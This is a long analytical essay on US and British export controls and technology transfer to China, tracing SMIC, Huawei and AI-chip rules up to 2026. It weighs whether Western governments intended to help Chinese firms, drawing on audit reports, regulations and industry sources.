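The Departments of Commerce, Defense and State all rejected the report's premise that they had a policy of keeping China two generations behind. They said officials judged each application individually under the published regulations. Commerce added that no policy-level official had told the auditors otherwise, but the under secretary had done so, and he confirmed it in January 2002, after leaving office. Commerce's written comments also acknowledged that it limited "certain exports" of chipmaking equipment to two generations behind, while approving better machines for some American-owned plants in China.

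There is good evidence that officials used a two-generation rule of thumb, since it comes from the people who ran the system, the exporters who dealt with them and Commerce's own reply. The departments were right that an unwritten rule of thumb does not amount to a policy. But their denial was awkward, because if they were not trying to maintain a two-generation gap, they had no stated view of how advanced China's chip industry should become.

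They had not studied the question either. Commerce had last assessed the foreign availability of chipmaking equipment in 1987. A 1985 Pentagon directive required a yearly assessment of how technology transfers affected American security, but GAO found in 2008 that the Pentagon had never completed one and had recently dropped the yearly requirement.

The Pentagon also disputed that China was only one generation behind, citing a 2001 RAND study. The auditors replied that the study used data from 1997, while theirs came from the plants in 2001. In an industry moving this fast, four-year-old data could be off by two generations.

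### The rule of June 2007

Five years later, the US government both tightened and loosened its controls on China in a single document. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions and Clarification of Export and Reexport Controls* (2007) took effect on 19 June. Its opening lines said the policy was to "facilitate U.S. exports to legitimate civilian end-users" in China while preventing exports that would strengthen China's military.

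The tightening covered about 20 kinds of product that did not normally need a licence for China, including certain aircraft engines, lasers and navigation systems. An exporter now needed a licence if it knew, or had reason to know, that the item was for a military use. Officials would refuse the licence if the export would make a "material contribution" to China's military capabilities and harm American security. For items already under national security controls, officials kept the looser test of a "direct and significant" contribution, but now applied it to China's military capabilities as a whole instead of the old list of five activities.

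Industry had objected strongly to the July 2006 proposal, which drew 57 comments running to more than 1,000 pages. The government then cut the number of control-list entries affected from 47 to 31. Simpler chipmaking equipment was among the items it dropped, because China could get it from countries outside Wassenaar. Some European governments had already said they would not adopt a similar control.

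The government expected the new requirement to cover only about $5 million of goods a year. A few sensitive items can matter out of proportion to their price, but the requirement was clearly not meant to shrink high-technology trade with China.

### How a Chinese firm became a trusted customer

The United States loosened its controls through the validated end-user programme, which let an approved company in China receive specified controlled items from any American exporter without a separate licence for each shipment. Either the company or an exporter could apply, naming the items and the sites that would use them.

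The Commerce Department checked the applicant's ownership, its record with earlier licences, whether the items it wanted suited its business, and what the intelligence agencies knew about it. A committee from Commerce, Defense, Energy and State then had 30 days to decide. It looked for a record of purely civilian work and good compliance, and for a willingness to admit American inspectors. Approval had to be unanimous, but a majority could withdraw it, the reverse of the Entity List's voting rule.

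Approved companies had to certify that they would use the items only at the named sites and only for civilian purposes. Commerce could attach further conditions, including limits on the type and technical level of the chips the companies made with the equipment.

Commerce hoped the programme would help American exporters and free its staff to examine less familiar buyers. It also wanted to influence how Chinese companies behaved. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote, in reply to a comment on the proposal, that companies with civilian credentials and a good record would "enjoy better access to controlled technology than their competitors". So the US government was offering some Chinese companies a commercial advantage over others in return for avoiding military work.

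It approved the first five companies in October 2007: SMIC, Hua Hong NEC, the Chinese operations of Applied Materials and National Semiconductor, and a joint venture that made composite parts for Boeing. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *New BIS Program Changes Export Rules on Targeted Products For Select Companies* (2007), the five had imported $54.3 million of American goods under licence the year before, about 18 per cent of all licensed exports to China.

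Both foundries could now receive chipmaking machines, chemical-handling equipment, chemicals, raw materials and pressure sensors without individual licences. SMIC's approval covered plants in Beijing, Shanghai, Chengdu and Tianjin, and Hua Hong NEC's covered Shanghai. The main gain was certainty, because a company ordering hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of machines for a plant needs to know that licensing won't delay any of them. Two approved companies told GAO that the programme made long-term planning easier.

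Two months later SMIC bought a licence to use IBM's 45-nanometre process to make mobile-phone chips. American companies were producing chips of that same generation in 2008. The two-generation limit did not stop a Chinese foundry from obtaining know-how at the frontier, either because officials approved the deal or because the rules didn't require their approval.

### Inspections without an agreement

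The programme depended on inspections, but the US Commerce Department launched it before China had agreed to them. In October 2007, the month of the first approvals, China's Ministry of Commerce forbade Chinese companies to host foreign officials for export-control inspections without its permission. It also asked Washington not to approve any more companies until the two sides had agreed on terms.

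GAO reported in September 2008 that the United States and China still had not agreed on how to inspect companies in the new programme. Commerce was trying to use a 2004 agreement, which covered checks on individually licensed shipments and required the buyer to obtain a statement from the Chinese ministry. The new programme had exempted companies from obtaining that statement, so Commerce had to ask them to get it voluntarily. Commerce had circulated draft procedures for choosing which companies to inspect but had none for the inspections themselves. The American export-control officer in Beijing told the auditors that she did not know how an inspection would work.

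Few companies used the programme. By June 2008 only one of the three companies approved to receive chipmaking equipment or materials had received anything under it, and about 94 per cent of the American chipmaking equipment sent to China still went under ordinary licences. Some suppliers kept their old licences to avoid the extra Chinese paperwork.

The auditors recommended suspending the programme until Washington had an inspection agreement and proper procedures. Commerce refused, arguing that the 2004 agreement was good enough. Between 2002 and 2007 it had approved 1,466 licences for chipmaking equipment and materials, 903 of which required an inspection after delivery. Its position would be easier to accept if it had let the auditors publish how many inspections it had carried out, but it withheld the number on the grounds that publishing it would help people evade the rules.

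SMIC was then at 65 nanometres, one generation behind the United States, but most of the Chinese industry was much further behind. About 82 per cent of China's capacity in 2006 made chips four to seven generations old, mainly for phones, televisions and other consumer goods.

### SMIC from trusted customer to Entity List

SMIC stayed on the list for nine years. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Amendment to the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) removed it that December, at SMIC's request and "not in response to activities of concern". The notice gave no reason for the request. SMIC could still buy American equipment with ordinary licences.

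In December 2020 the Commerce Department put SMIC on the Entity List, citing its ties to China's military industry. Officials were to refuse licences by default for items needed only to make chips at 10 nanometres or below, and to judge other applications case by case. Unlike the old two-generation practice, this limit was published and did not move, so SMIC would fall further behind with every new generation unless it found a way round the limit. By 2023 SMIC was nevertheless making 7-nanometre chips for a Huawei phone.

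The listing has not stopped SMIC from growing. In the third quarter of 2026, its revenue reached a record $3.19 billion and its net profit more than doubled from a year earlier, according to the state-run Global Times (Ma, 2026, *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*). Customers in China provided 90.8 per cent of its sales and American customers 7.8 per cent. SMIC has some foreign business, but it is much less of a global supplier than China's railway or telephone-equipment makers.

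### The Korean and Taiwanese plants

By then the programme mattered mostly to foreign companies with plants in China. After Washington restricted chipmaking equipment for China much more broadly in October 2022, South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix needed permission to keep supplying their memory-chip plants there. Commerce granted it through the validated end-user list, widening SK Hynix's status in 2023. TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry, had a similar permission for its plant in Nanjing.

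In August 2025 the US government reversed its position on the programme, calling it a "loophole" because it let foreign companies send chipmaking technology to China without individual licences, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS to Revoke VEU Status for China Facilities* (2025). Allowing such exports had been the programme's purpose in 2007. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) removed three plants from the programme with effect from 31 December 2025: Samsung's, SK Hynix's and one in Dalian that SK Hynix had bought from Intel. TSMC lost its permission on the same date.

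All three companies received one-year licences for 2026 instead. SiliconANGLE's *Samsung, SK Hynix receive US approval to ship American chipmaking gear* (2025) reported that the Korean companies would have to reapply every year. The licences limit quantities and exclude equipment for upgrading or expanding the plants (Nam, *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion*, Korea Times, 2026). The plants can keep running, but they will fall further behind as the industry advances.

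SK Hynix has tested how firmly Washington will hold to this. Its American subsidiary, Solidigm, was considering building two memory-chip plants in New York State for about $45 billion, and wanted to pay for them partly by producing more in Dalian. SK Hynix argued that filling an empty production hall there would not count as expansion because it had built the hall in 2023. Commerce officials were keen on the American plants and met Solidigm nearly ten times, but they held up the licences, according to TechSpot's *US export restrictions on China threaten SK Hynix's plans* (2026).

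In early December 2026 Solidigm gave up its option to lease the New York site, Ma (2026) reported in *SK Hynix scraps $45 billion New York chip plan*, citing Reuters. Chinese analysts blamed the export controls. Days earlier, Lee (2026) had similarly complained in *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea* that Washington was burdening the companies whose investment it wanted. The licences were probably not the only obstacle, because SK Hynix had also stopped considering a stock-market listing for Solidigm in October, citing market conditions. Still, Washington knew that it might lose a very large factory at home and did not give way. That is strong evidence that it now means to hold back chip production in China, even in plants owned by companies from allied countries.

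### Growth below the frontier

From the late 1990s to about 2016, the US government wanted civilian chipmakers in China to have American equipment. Its reasons were mainly commercial, though it also saw the validated end-user programme as a way to focus on riskier buyers and reward companies for avoiding military work. European and Japanese authorities also approved such sales and did not share Washington's worry about them, but nothing suggests they had a strategic reason to improve China's chipmaking.

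US officials accepted that Chinese plants would master chipmaking and tried to keep them behind the frontier. They used a moving limit, which made sense only if they expected the buyer to keep improving, so they cannot have been trying to keep China from learning. They enforced the limit poorly, refusing few sales, inspecting hardly any plants and never studying the sales' combined effect. That looks more like inattention than a hidden wish for China to catch up, since officials who wanted that would have had no reason to set a limit.

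The evidence on worldwide sales is thinner. In 2002, GAO quoted the State Department as expecting the new plants to put China on the map "in terms of capacity in the global market". The US government therefore foresaw that Chinese foundries might compete abroad, but it still approved most of the equipment. The makers of the 2007 programme intended it to help American companies sell to SMIC, not to help SMIC sell worldwide.

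## Huawei: the Chinese firm that became a global supplier

SMIC makes nine-tenths of its sales in China, but Huawei, which builds telephone networks and makes phones, was earning three-quarters of its revenue abroad by 2008. It is now the world's largest maker of telecommunications equipment. *Backfire* (Balbontin 2025), a study for the think tank ITIF, found that in September 2025 more than 3.2 billion people outside China lived in countries whose 5G networks used Huawei's equipment. If any Western government wanted a Chinese firm to become a global supplier, Huawei's history should contain evidence of it.

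### What Huawei took from abroad and what it got at home

Ren Zhengfei, a former military engineer, founded Huawei in Shenzhen in 1987 to resell telephone equipment. Its engineers took apart Chinese and foreign products and learned to make their own digital switches (the machines that connect calls). Huawei sold these switches in rural areas. In 1996 the company won its first contract outside mainland China, in Hong Kong. It then expanded into Russia, Africa and Latin America.

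Western companies helped Huawei learn. *The Huawei Moment* (Rubin, Loera Martinez and colleagues, 2021), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, lists joint ventures with AT&T, Intel, Lucent, Nokia and Texas Instruments. By the early 2000s Huawei also had ten research centres with European and American partners. In the late 1990s it hired IBM consultants to reorganise how it developed products and managed its supplies. After the Canadian equipment maker Nortel collapsed, Huawei hired some of its researchers, including Wen Tong, who later led Huawei's work on 5G.

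Huawei also bought heavily from American companies, which by 2019 accounted for a third of its expenses and 33 of its 92 main suppliers. They sold it chips, phone software and chip-design software. A company learns little about making chips by buying finished ones, but it can use design software to build its own know-how. By 2012 Huawei's chip-design subsidiary, HiSilicon, had produced at least 120 designs.

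Huawei may have stolen some of what it learned. In 2003 Cisco, an American maker of routers, accused Huawei of copying its software. Huawei admitted that an employee had copied 2 per cent of the software in its routers, and the companies later settled. American prosecutors have since accused Huawei of stealing trade secrets from several firms, including T-Mobile's design for a phone-testing robot called Tappy. They also accused it of offering bonuses to staff who obtained competitors' confidential information. Huawei pleaded not guilty.

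The company spent heavily on its own research. It had 3,500 people working on 3G, and by its own account spent more than $600 million on 5G between 2009 and 2013, years before anyone could buy a 5G phone. It could afford such early research partly because of the Chinese government, which named it a national champion in 1996 and protected its home market. State-owned phone companies gave it large contracts, and Chinese state banks made 99 loans, worth about $14.8 billion, to foreign customers to buy its equipment.

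ITIF puts total state support up to 2019 at $75 billion. More than $46 billion of that was credit, which has to be repaid, so the subsidy was worth less than $75 billion. It was still very large, and Ren himself said that without protection "Huawei would no longer exist". Rubin and colleagues think Huawei grew so fast largely because of state support. But ZTE, a state-owned rival, also had generous support and never grew as large, so Huawei's research and management must have contributed too.

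### How the United States lost its own suppliers

In 1999 the world's two largest telecommunications equipment makers were Lucent, an American company, and Nortel. By 2009 Lucent had merged with a French company and Nortel had failed.

For most of the twentieth century AT&T ran American telephone service as a monopoly, with the government's agreement. It owned a manufacturer, Western Electric, and a research organisation, Bell Labs, whose scientists invented the transistor. Guaranteed revenue from telephone customers let Bell Labs work on problems for years without pressure for quick profits. In 1982 AT&T settled an antitrust case by agreeing to give up its local telephone companies. In the mid-1990s it spun off its manufacturing business and most of Bell Labs as Lucent.

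Equipment sales slumped after 2000. Lucent spun off two divisions and cut its research spending from an average of about $5 billion a year in 1998–2000 to about $1.2 billion in 2004–06. That left it with few new products when the market recovered, just as Huawei arrived with lower prices. Lucent merged with Alcatel of France in 2006, and Nokia of Finland later bought the combined company.

No other American company took Lucent's place, probably because profit margins on network equipment were low. In 2020 Huawei's margin was about 8 per cent, Ericsson's 6 and Nokia's 3, while the big American software and internet companies had margins between 21 and 42 per cent. A new generation of mobile network also takes 10 to 15 years to develop, and American technology companies usually plan their research three to five years ahead.

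In 2006 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science and technology, warned that the United States would increasingly have to buy communications technology from abroad and that other countries could plant security holes in the equipment. It identified China, and Huawei in particular, as a growing threat. Neither the National Security Council nor the White House science office organised a response.

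Rubin and colleagues attribute this inaction to two beliefs. Officials thought trade would make China a more responsible power, so a campaign against a Chinese telephone company would have undermined their policy. They also thought of national security mainly in terms of weapons and disputed territory, and left commercial technology to the market. A former National Security Council official recalled that countering Huawei would have required a kind of industrial policy that many people in power could not accept.

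The problem had been foreseen by 2006, but the warning did not lead to a decision in Washington, and most senior officials seem not to have considered it. The timing is also evidence against a plan to help Huawei, since AT&T agreed to its break-up five years before Huawei existed. The Justice Department sought the break-up to increase competition and lower prices for American callers.

The United States lost its own manufacturers, but it can still buy 5G networks from friendly suppliers such as Nokia and the Swedish company Ericsson. Rubin and colleagues present the American choice too starkly, as one between Huawei and a costly delay. They are right, though, that the European equipment was usually more expensive and in most cases less advanced.

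### Closed networks, open exports

The US government resisted Huawei's expansion in the United States. In 2008 Huawei and Bain Capital, an American investment firm, dropped a joint bid for the network-equipment maker 3Com after American security reviewers objected. In 2010 Huawei tried to buy 3Leaf Systems, a small Californian computer company, but later withdrew, according to the legal news site JD Supra. In October 2012 the House Intelligence Committee reported that using equipment from Huawei and ZTE in critical American systems "could undermine core U.S. national-security interests". Press reports that month said a White House review had found no evidence that Huawei had spied on the United States, but had found careless programming that others could exploit.

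These actions kept Huawei away from American companies and networks but did almost nothing to restrict American exports to Huawei. Before 2019, an American chip could end up in a Huawei network in Kenya without any official in Washington deciding whether to allow it. Christopher Ford, then an assistant secretary of state, wrote in *U.S. National Security Export Controls and Huawei* (2020) that most American exports to Huawei had needed no licence before that year, and that the licensing requirement gave officials their first view of what the company was buying.

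Before 2019, the United States limited Huawei's sales in the American market while American companies supplied parts for the products it sold elsewhere. The limits suggest that the government was not trying to make Huawei a global supplier. But it does not seem to have been set on stopping the company either, since it did not restrict Huawei's supply of American chips.

Huawei acted on the 2012 report sooner than Washington did. It said it had lost interest in the American market, where its sales were only about $1 billion. Between 2013 and 2020 it more than tripled its research spending, adjusted for inflation, and began work on an operating system that could replace Google's.

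### BT's contract and the missing ministers

Britain allowed Huawei to supply its main telephone company, BT. In 2003 BT began a £10 billion upgrade of its network and told government officials that Huawei was interested in becoming a supplier. The officials set up a working group to see whether they could block the deal. A 1984 law gave the government that power, but the government would have had to compensate BT, perhaps with hundreds of millions of pounds. The officials also feared a diplomatic and trade dispute with China.

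In 2004 the government's intelligence and security coordinator wrote to BT that it would have to take "its own commercial decision on such matters". The trade secretary, Patricia Hewitt, discussed the contract with BT in 2005, but only its effects on competition and British business. Her officials did not mention security. In March 2005 a government advisory centre recommended that telephone companies avoid equipment from untrusted suppliers. BT awarded Huawei the contract that December.

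Ministers first heard of the security concerns in January 2006, when the coordinator asked the home secretary to let the government help BT monitor Huawei's work. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, which oversees the intelligence agencies, reconstructed these events in *Foreign involvement in the Critical National Infrastructure* (2013). The Cabinet Office first told the committee that the government could not have blocked the contract, then admitted that it could have. The committee wrote that it was "shocked" that officials had not even informed ministers.

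In the *Government Response to the Intelligence and Security Committee’s Report of Session 2013-14* (2013), UK ministers agreed that officials should have told them. They also defended their efforts to build economic ties with China.

The committee's account is strong evidence because it draws on testimony that embarrassed the officials who gave it. It shows that British officials foresaw a risk of espionage and sabotage on the network and accepted it to avoid a large bill and a quarrel with Beijing. Nothing in the account suggests that they wanted Huawei to prosper, or that they considered what a contract with BT would do for its reputation abroad.

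### The evaluation centre

As Huawei won orders from other British operators, the government persuaded it to pay for a centre that would inspect its products. The Cyber Security Evaluation Centre, known as the Cell, opened in November 2010. Its British staff had security clearance, and its director had been a deputy director of GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency. The staff mainly checked updates to Huawei's equipment before operators installed them, because GCHQ's security experts thought an update was the most likely place for someone to hide malicious code.

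The arrangement had weaknesses. The inspectors worked for the company they were inspecting. Using the centre was optional, and only three of the five operators that bought from Huawei did so. Huawei did not release all the code the inspectors needed until March 2012. GCHQ told the committee that nobody could read more than a million lines of code and be sure of having found everything.

The Intelligence and Security Committee wanted GCHQ, rather than Huawei, to employ the evaluation centre's staff. The prime minister's national security adviser examined the question in the UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013). The staff stayed on Huawei's payroll, under a new oversight board that GCHQ chaired.

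GCHQ wanted to keep the staff inside Huawei because it thought they could influence the company better as employees. It also argued that to manage the risk in the long term, Britain had to "raise the engineering and security competence" of Huawei's researchers in China. So a Western intelligence agency did intend to make Chinese engineers better at their jobs. Its motive was defensive, since Huawei's equipment was already in British networks and badly written software would leave those networks open to attack by anyone. But better software would also make Huawei's products easier to sell.

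Huawei could cite British approval when selling to other countries, which the committee saw as a good commercial reason for the company to cooperate. In 2012 Huawei announced a £1.2 billion research investment in Britain, which the government welcomed. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign-policy institute, other European governments that were undecided about Huawei used Britain's belief that it could manage the risk as political cover.

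### Why Britain changed its mind

In January 2020 the British government decided to keep Huawei out of the core of its 5G networks but allow it up to 35 per cent of the outer part, which connects phones and other devices to the masts. In July it instead told operators to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment after 31 December 2020 and to remove all of it by the end of 2027.

The UK Government's *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027* (2020) gave new American sanctions as the reason for the ban. In May, Washington had moved to cut Huawei off from chips made with American technology. British security experts concluded that Huawei would have to rebuild its supply chain with replacements they could not vouch for. The government did not say it had found Huawei spying. Washington and many Conservative MPs had already been pressing for a ban, so the technical advice probably wasn't the only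 reason.

Civil Service World's *UK 5G network faces three-year delay and £2bn extra cost* described the delay and expense the decision would cause. By accepting both, the government showed it was serious about limiting Huawei. Even so, it gave broadband operators a slower and gentler transition because it did not want them to depend on a single remaining supplier.

By September 2025, six American allies, including Britain, France and Germany, were phasing Huawei out of their 5G networks. Nine others still used it, among them Italy, Spain, the Netherlands and South Korea.

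### From the Entity List to chips made in Taiwan

In January 2019 the US Justice Department published charges against Huawei that included bank fraud and breaking sanctions. Ford's bureau at the State Department then nominated the company for the Entity List. The Commerce Department added Huawei and 68 affiliates in May 2019 and another 46 in August, citing the allegation that Huawei had evaded sanctions on Iran. Ford gave wider reasons: theft of technology, Huawei's work for the Chinese armed forces, and its sale of surveillance equipment to the police. His paper defends a policy he had helped make, so it is better evidence of what the administration wanted to stop than of what Huawei had done.

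Officials would now normally refuse licences to supply Huawei, but Commerce issued temporary permissions so that customers could keep existing networks and phones working. It renewed these every 90 days until August 2020.

The listing had a large gap. It covered American goods and foreign goods with significant American content, but a chip can depend on American technology without containing any. Take a processor for a Huawei phone:

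1. HiSilicon's engineers in Shenzhen design it with American software.
2. TSMC makes it in Taiwan, in a plant that uses American machines.
3. TSMC ships it to a phone factory in China.

The processor has no American parts and never enters the United States. In 2019 TSMC could sell it to Huawei without asking Washington.

In May 2020 the Commerce Department closed the gap by extending the foreign direct product rule, which treats some foreign goods as subject to American law because of the technology used to make them. The rule now covered chips that Huawei or its listed affiliates had designed, if the manufacturer used controlled American software or equipment and knew that the chips were going to one of those companies. TSMC therefore needed an American licence to ship the processor.

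Huawei could still try to buy standard chips that other companies had designed, so in August 2020 Commerce extended the rule to cover them. Commerce could make TSMC, a Taiwanese company, comply because TSMC could not run its most advanced plants without American machines. During the Cold War, Washington had already claimed authority over foreign goods made with American know-how, but in 2020 it used that authority to try to cut one company off from nearly every advanced chip plant in the world.

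For about four years, the United States withheld the best chips from Huawei but let American companies sell it older ones. In November 2020 Qualcomm and Intel announced that they had licences to sell Huawei certain products, including chips for older 4G phones. Qualcomm earned $560 million from Huawei between October 2023 and May 2024, when the government revoked both companies' licences. Microsoft's permission to supply Windows for Huawei laptops expired in March 2025.

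### Did the controls backfire?

Balbontin argues that they did. In his summary, he puts Huawei's share of the world telecommunications equipment market at 34 per cent in 2024, up two percentage points from 2018. In his introduction, he has it rising from 29 to 31 per cent. The gain is two points in both versions, but his figures for 2024 differ by three, so the safest reading is that Huawei roughly held its position.

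Huawei did well to hold its position, but this does not show that the controls helped it, since it might have gained much more without them. The world market also includes China, so Huawei could lose customers abroad and keep its world share by selling more at home. The state-owned operator China Mobile gave it 60 per cent of its contracts for 5G stations in 2021. Huawei's revenue also suggests a shift towards the home market, with China providing 59 per cent of it in 2019 and 71 per cent in 2024.

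Huawei had also begun preparing for the controls before they arrived. It increased its stock of raw materials, including electronic components, by more than 86 per cent between 2017 and 2018. Research behind its operating system, HarmonyOS, probably dates from 2014 or earlier. ITIF uses these preparations to explain why the controls failed to cripple Huawei, but the preparations also weaken the argument that the controls caused its later inventions. The controls more plausibly changed the timing and scale of those inventions. Once Huawei could no longer offer Google's apps to foreign customers, it had a strong reason to finish its own system quickly.

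Balbontin's other main finding is that American suppliers lost at least $33 billion in sales to Huawei between 2021 and 2024. Nobody outside the government knows how much they sold under licence, so he had to estimate it. He assumed that Huawei spent 15 per cent of its operating costs on American suppliers under the controls, and would have kept spending about 33 per cent without the controls. In the simplest case, American suppliers lost $1.8 billion in sales for every $10 billion of Huawei's operating costs. He then varied how fast Huawei would have grown and whether it would have moved away from American suppliers anyway.

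He chose 15 per cent to be cautious, since anecdotal evidence pointed to between 5 and 10. But the result measures lost sales to Huawei, not lost sales overall. When Huawei's phone business collapsed, customers bought phones from Apple, Samsung and Xiaomi, which also use American chips. His best example of a real loss is that of Teradyne, an American maker of chip-testing machines. The United States had not coordinated the controls with Japan, so Huawei switched to a Japanese competitor, Advantest. Advantest's share of the world market rose from 43 per cent in 2020 to 58 per cent in 2024, though the boom in AI chips, many of which its machines test, probably helped.

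### The damage and the recovery

Two years after the 2020 rule, the controls appeared to have worked. The Heritage Foundation's *Winning the Tech Battle With China* (2022) reported that Huawei's revenue had fallen by almost 30 per cent in 2021, and its consumer business by nearly half. Huawei's share of the world smartphone market dropped from 15 per cent in 2020 to 3 per cent in 2021. The damage came late because Huawei had stockpiled chips. Part of the fall reflects Huawei's 2020 sale of Honor, its cheaper phone brand, which continued to operate under a group that included state-backed investors.

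HiSilicon fared even worse. In the spring of 2020 it was the world's third-largest supplier of smartphone processors, with 16 per cent of the market. Two years later its share had fallen to zero because TSMC could no longer make its chips, though HiSilicon could still design good ones.

Huawei's recovery has undercut the Heritage Foundation's conclusion that the firm's failure showed China's inability to become self-reliant in technology. By 2023 SMIC was making advanced processors for Huawei's phones, and by early 2025 HiSilicon had 4 per cent of the world market again. In China, Huawei was roughly level with Xiaomi as the most popular phone brand. It now also sells AI chips that Chinese customers use in place of Nvidia's.

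Huawei's revenue continued to recover in 2026. Telecompaper's *Huawei profits fall in H1 on revenues up 10%* put first-half revenue at 467.8 billion yuan (about $70 billion), slightly more than the 454 billion yuan Huawei reported for the first half of 2020, before it lost access to TSMC. But net profit fell by 36 per cent to 23.8 billion yuan, a drop that BNN Bloomberg's *Huawei H1 profit drop quickens to 36 per cent* (2026) attributed to soaring input costs and heavier spending on research.

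Huawei's R&D spending reached a record 121.4 billion yuan, about 26 per cent of revenue, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei’s First-Half Profit Falls 36% Amid Record R&D Spending*. Some of it presumably pays for replacing suppliers that Huawei lost, but the company is also expanding into cars and AI, and a worldwide shortage of memory chips has raised costs for every phone maker. The 36 per cent fall in first-half profit is therefore weak evidence about the effect of the controls. In the third quarter, phone shipments in China fell by 15.4 per cent while Huawei's grew, according to TechNode's *Huawei grows as China’s smartphone shipments fall 15.4% in third quarter* (2026).

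The controls hurt Huawei badly for about three years, and it remains a minor phone brand outside China, but they did not destroy it or drive it out of the network business. Both sides have good evidence, but Heritage's figures date from near Huawei's low point and Balbontin's from after much of its recovery.

### Who wanted Huawei to succeed

Western governments mostly let companies transfer technology to Huawei without making a decision about it. To make money, companies formed joint ventures with Huawei, sold it chips and gave it advice, and until 2019 most American exports to Huawei needed no licence. Ford wrote that America's "embrace" of China had been perhaps the critical component in China's rise, but he was describing the effect of an open trade policy, and he then accused Beijing of abusing American goodwill.

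Before 2012, senior American officials gave little thought to Huawei's mastery of the technology, despite the 2006 warning. Britain did want Huawei's engineers to improve, in order to protect networks that already depended on them. This was a security motive, but much narrower than the Reagan administration's wish for a stronger China.

The United States limited Huawei's sales in its own market from early on, and from about 2018 it also pressed other governments to exclude the company, even though American suppliers stood to lose one of their largest customers. Britain accepted Huawei as a global supplier, and its approval probably helped the company win other customers, but British officials were trying to avoid a dispute and ministers wanted investment. The Chinese government, by contrast, sought worldwide sales for Huawei and lent the company's customers the money to buy from it.

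## AI chips from 2022 to 2026: denial or dependence

Huawei now sells AI chips to Chinese customers who would once have bought Nvidia's. Nvidia, a Californian company, designs most of the chips that companies use to train and run AI models, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan. Since 2022, the US government has tried to keep Nvidia's best chips out of China. For part of that time, it has also tried to keep Chinese programmers using Nvidia's less powerful chips.

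### A new goal for export controls

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser, said in a speech that the United States had previously tried to stay "only a couple of generations ahead" in key technologies, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. The earlier approach he described was much the same as a policy that three departments had denied having twenty years before, when Congress's auditors were told that there was no policy of keeping China two generations behind.

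The new controls followed on 7 October. Exporters now needed a licence to send the most powerful AI chips to China, and officials would normally refuse it. The Commerce Department extended the foreign direct product rule, which it had used against Huawei, so that the controls also covered chips made in Taiwan. It restricted exports of American equipment to Chinese plants that made advanced processors or memory chips. It also forbade Americans to help such plants without a licence, and within days toolmakers told their American engineers to stop working there.

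This was a policy of denial, which means withholding a technology to slow a rival's progress. A law firm's summary on JD Supra described the rule as "squarely directed" at the sourcing, production and development of Chinese chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security later wrote that the controls were meant to restrict China's ability to buy advanced chips and to make those "critical for military advantage". Like the limit on SMIC, these limits did not rise as the industry advanced.

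### What the rules measure

An AI chip does enormous numbers of simple multiplications and additions. Regulators rate it by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992.

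The October 2022 limit was 4,800, just below the A100's score. But the rule covered a chip only if it could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Developers train a large model on thousands of chips, and if the links between them are slow, the chips are idle much of the time.

Nvidia therefore slowed the links. Its H800 had the same computing power as the H100, then its best chip, and that was more than three times the limit. But the H800's links ran at 400 gigabytes a second, so Nvidia could sell it to China without a licence. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, later trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. According to its technical report, its engineers set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to handle communication. The slower links required some extra work but did not prevent the training.

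In October 2023 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the link-speed test in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Any data-centre chip that scored 4,800 or more now needed a licence, which ended sales of the H800. For weaker chips, officials also considered performance density, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, because a buyer can combine many small, dense chips to do the work of a large one. A chip that scored at least 2,400 but less than 4,800 escaped the controls only if its density was below 1.6, while the limit for one that scored between 1,600 and 2,400 was 3.2.

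Nvidia then designed the H20. It scores 2,368, about one per cent below the 2,400 line. Its area is 814 square millimetres, which gives it a density of 2.9.

| Chip | Score (TPP) | Link speed (GB per second) | Memory speed (TB per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2.0 |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | 3.4 |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | 3.4 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4.0 |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 900 | 4.8 |

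The H20 has only 15 per cent of the H100's computing power, but its memory is faster, since the rules did not limit memory speed. Memory speed matters most when a company runs a finished model. To produce each word of an answer, the chip has to read much of the model out of memory, and this often takes longer than the arithmetic. The H20 was therefore poorly suited to training models but good for answering users' questions.

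Nvidia broke no law with either design. A company with a large market will design products right up to whatever limit the regulator sets. In December 2023 the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, warned that if a company redesigned a chip around a limit so that China could use it for AI, she would control it "the very next day", but the government took 16 months to control the H20.

### The H20 reversals

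In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, citing the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia expected to lose $5.5 billion on inventory and commitments. The licence requirement followed a series of rules issued in the last weeks of the Biden administration and the first weeks of Trump's. Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) describes those rules as expanding the controls on chips, equipment and related technology.

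Three months later the administration changed its mind, and Nvidia announced in July that it would get its licences. Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, said on CNBC that the United States would keep its three best chips from China but sell enough of the fourth best to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack".

Lutnick was describing a dependence strategy, which means selling a technology to a rival so that it keeps relying on the seller and doesn't build a substitute. The dependence comes mainly from software. Programmers who use Nvidia's chips write their code with CUDA, a set of tools that works only on those chips. A laboratory that switches to Huawei's chips has to rewrite and retune parts of its code and use less mature tools, so it will probably delay switching if it can still buy from Nvidia. Once it switches, the faults it reports help Huawei improve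 its tools for later customers.

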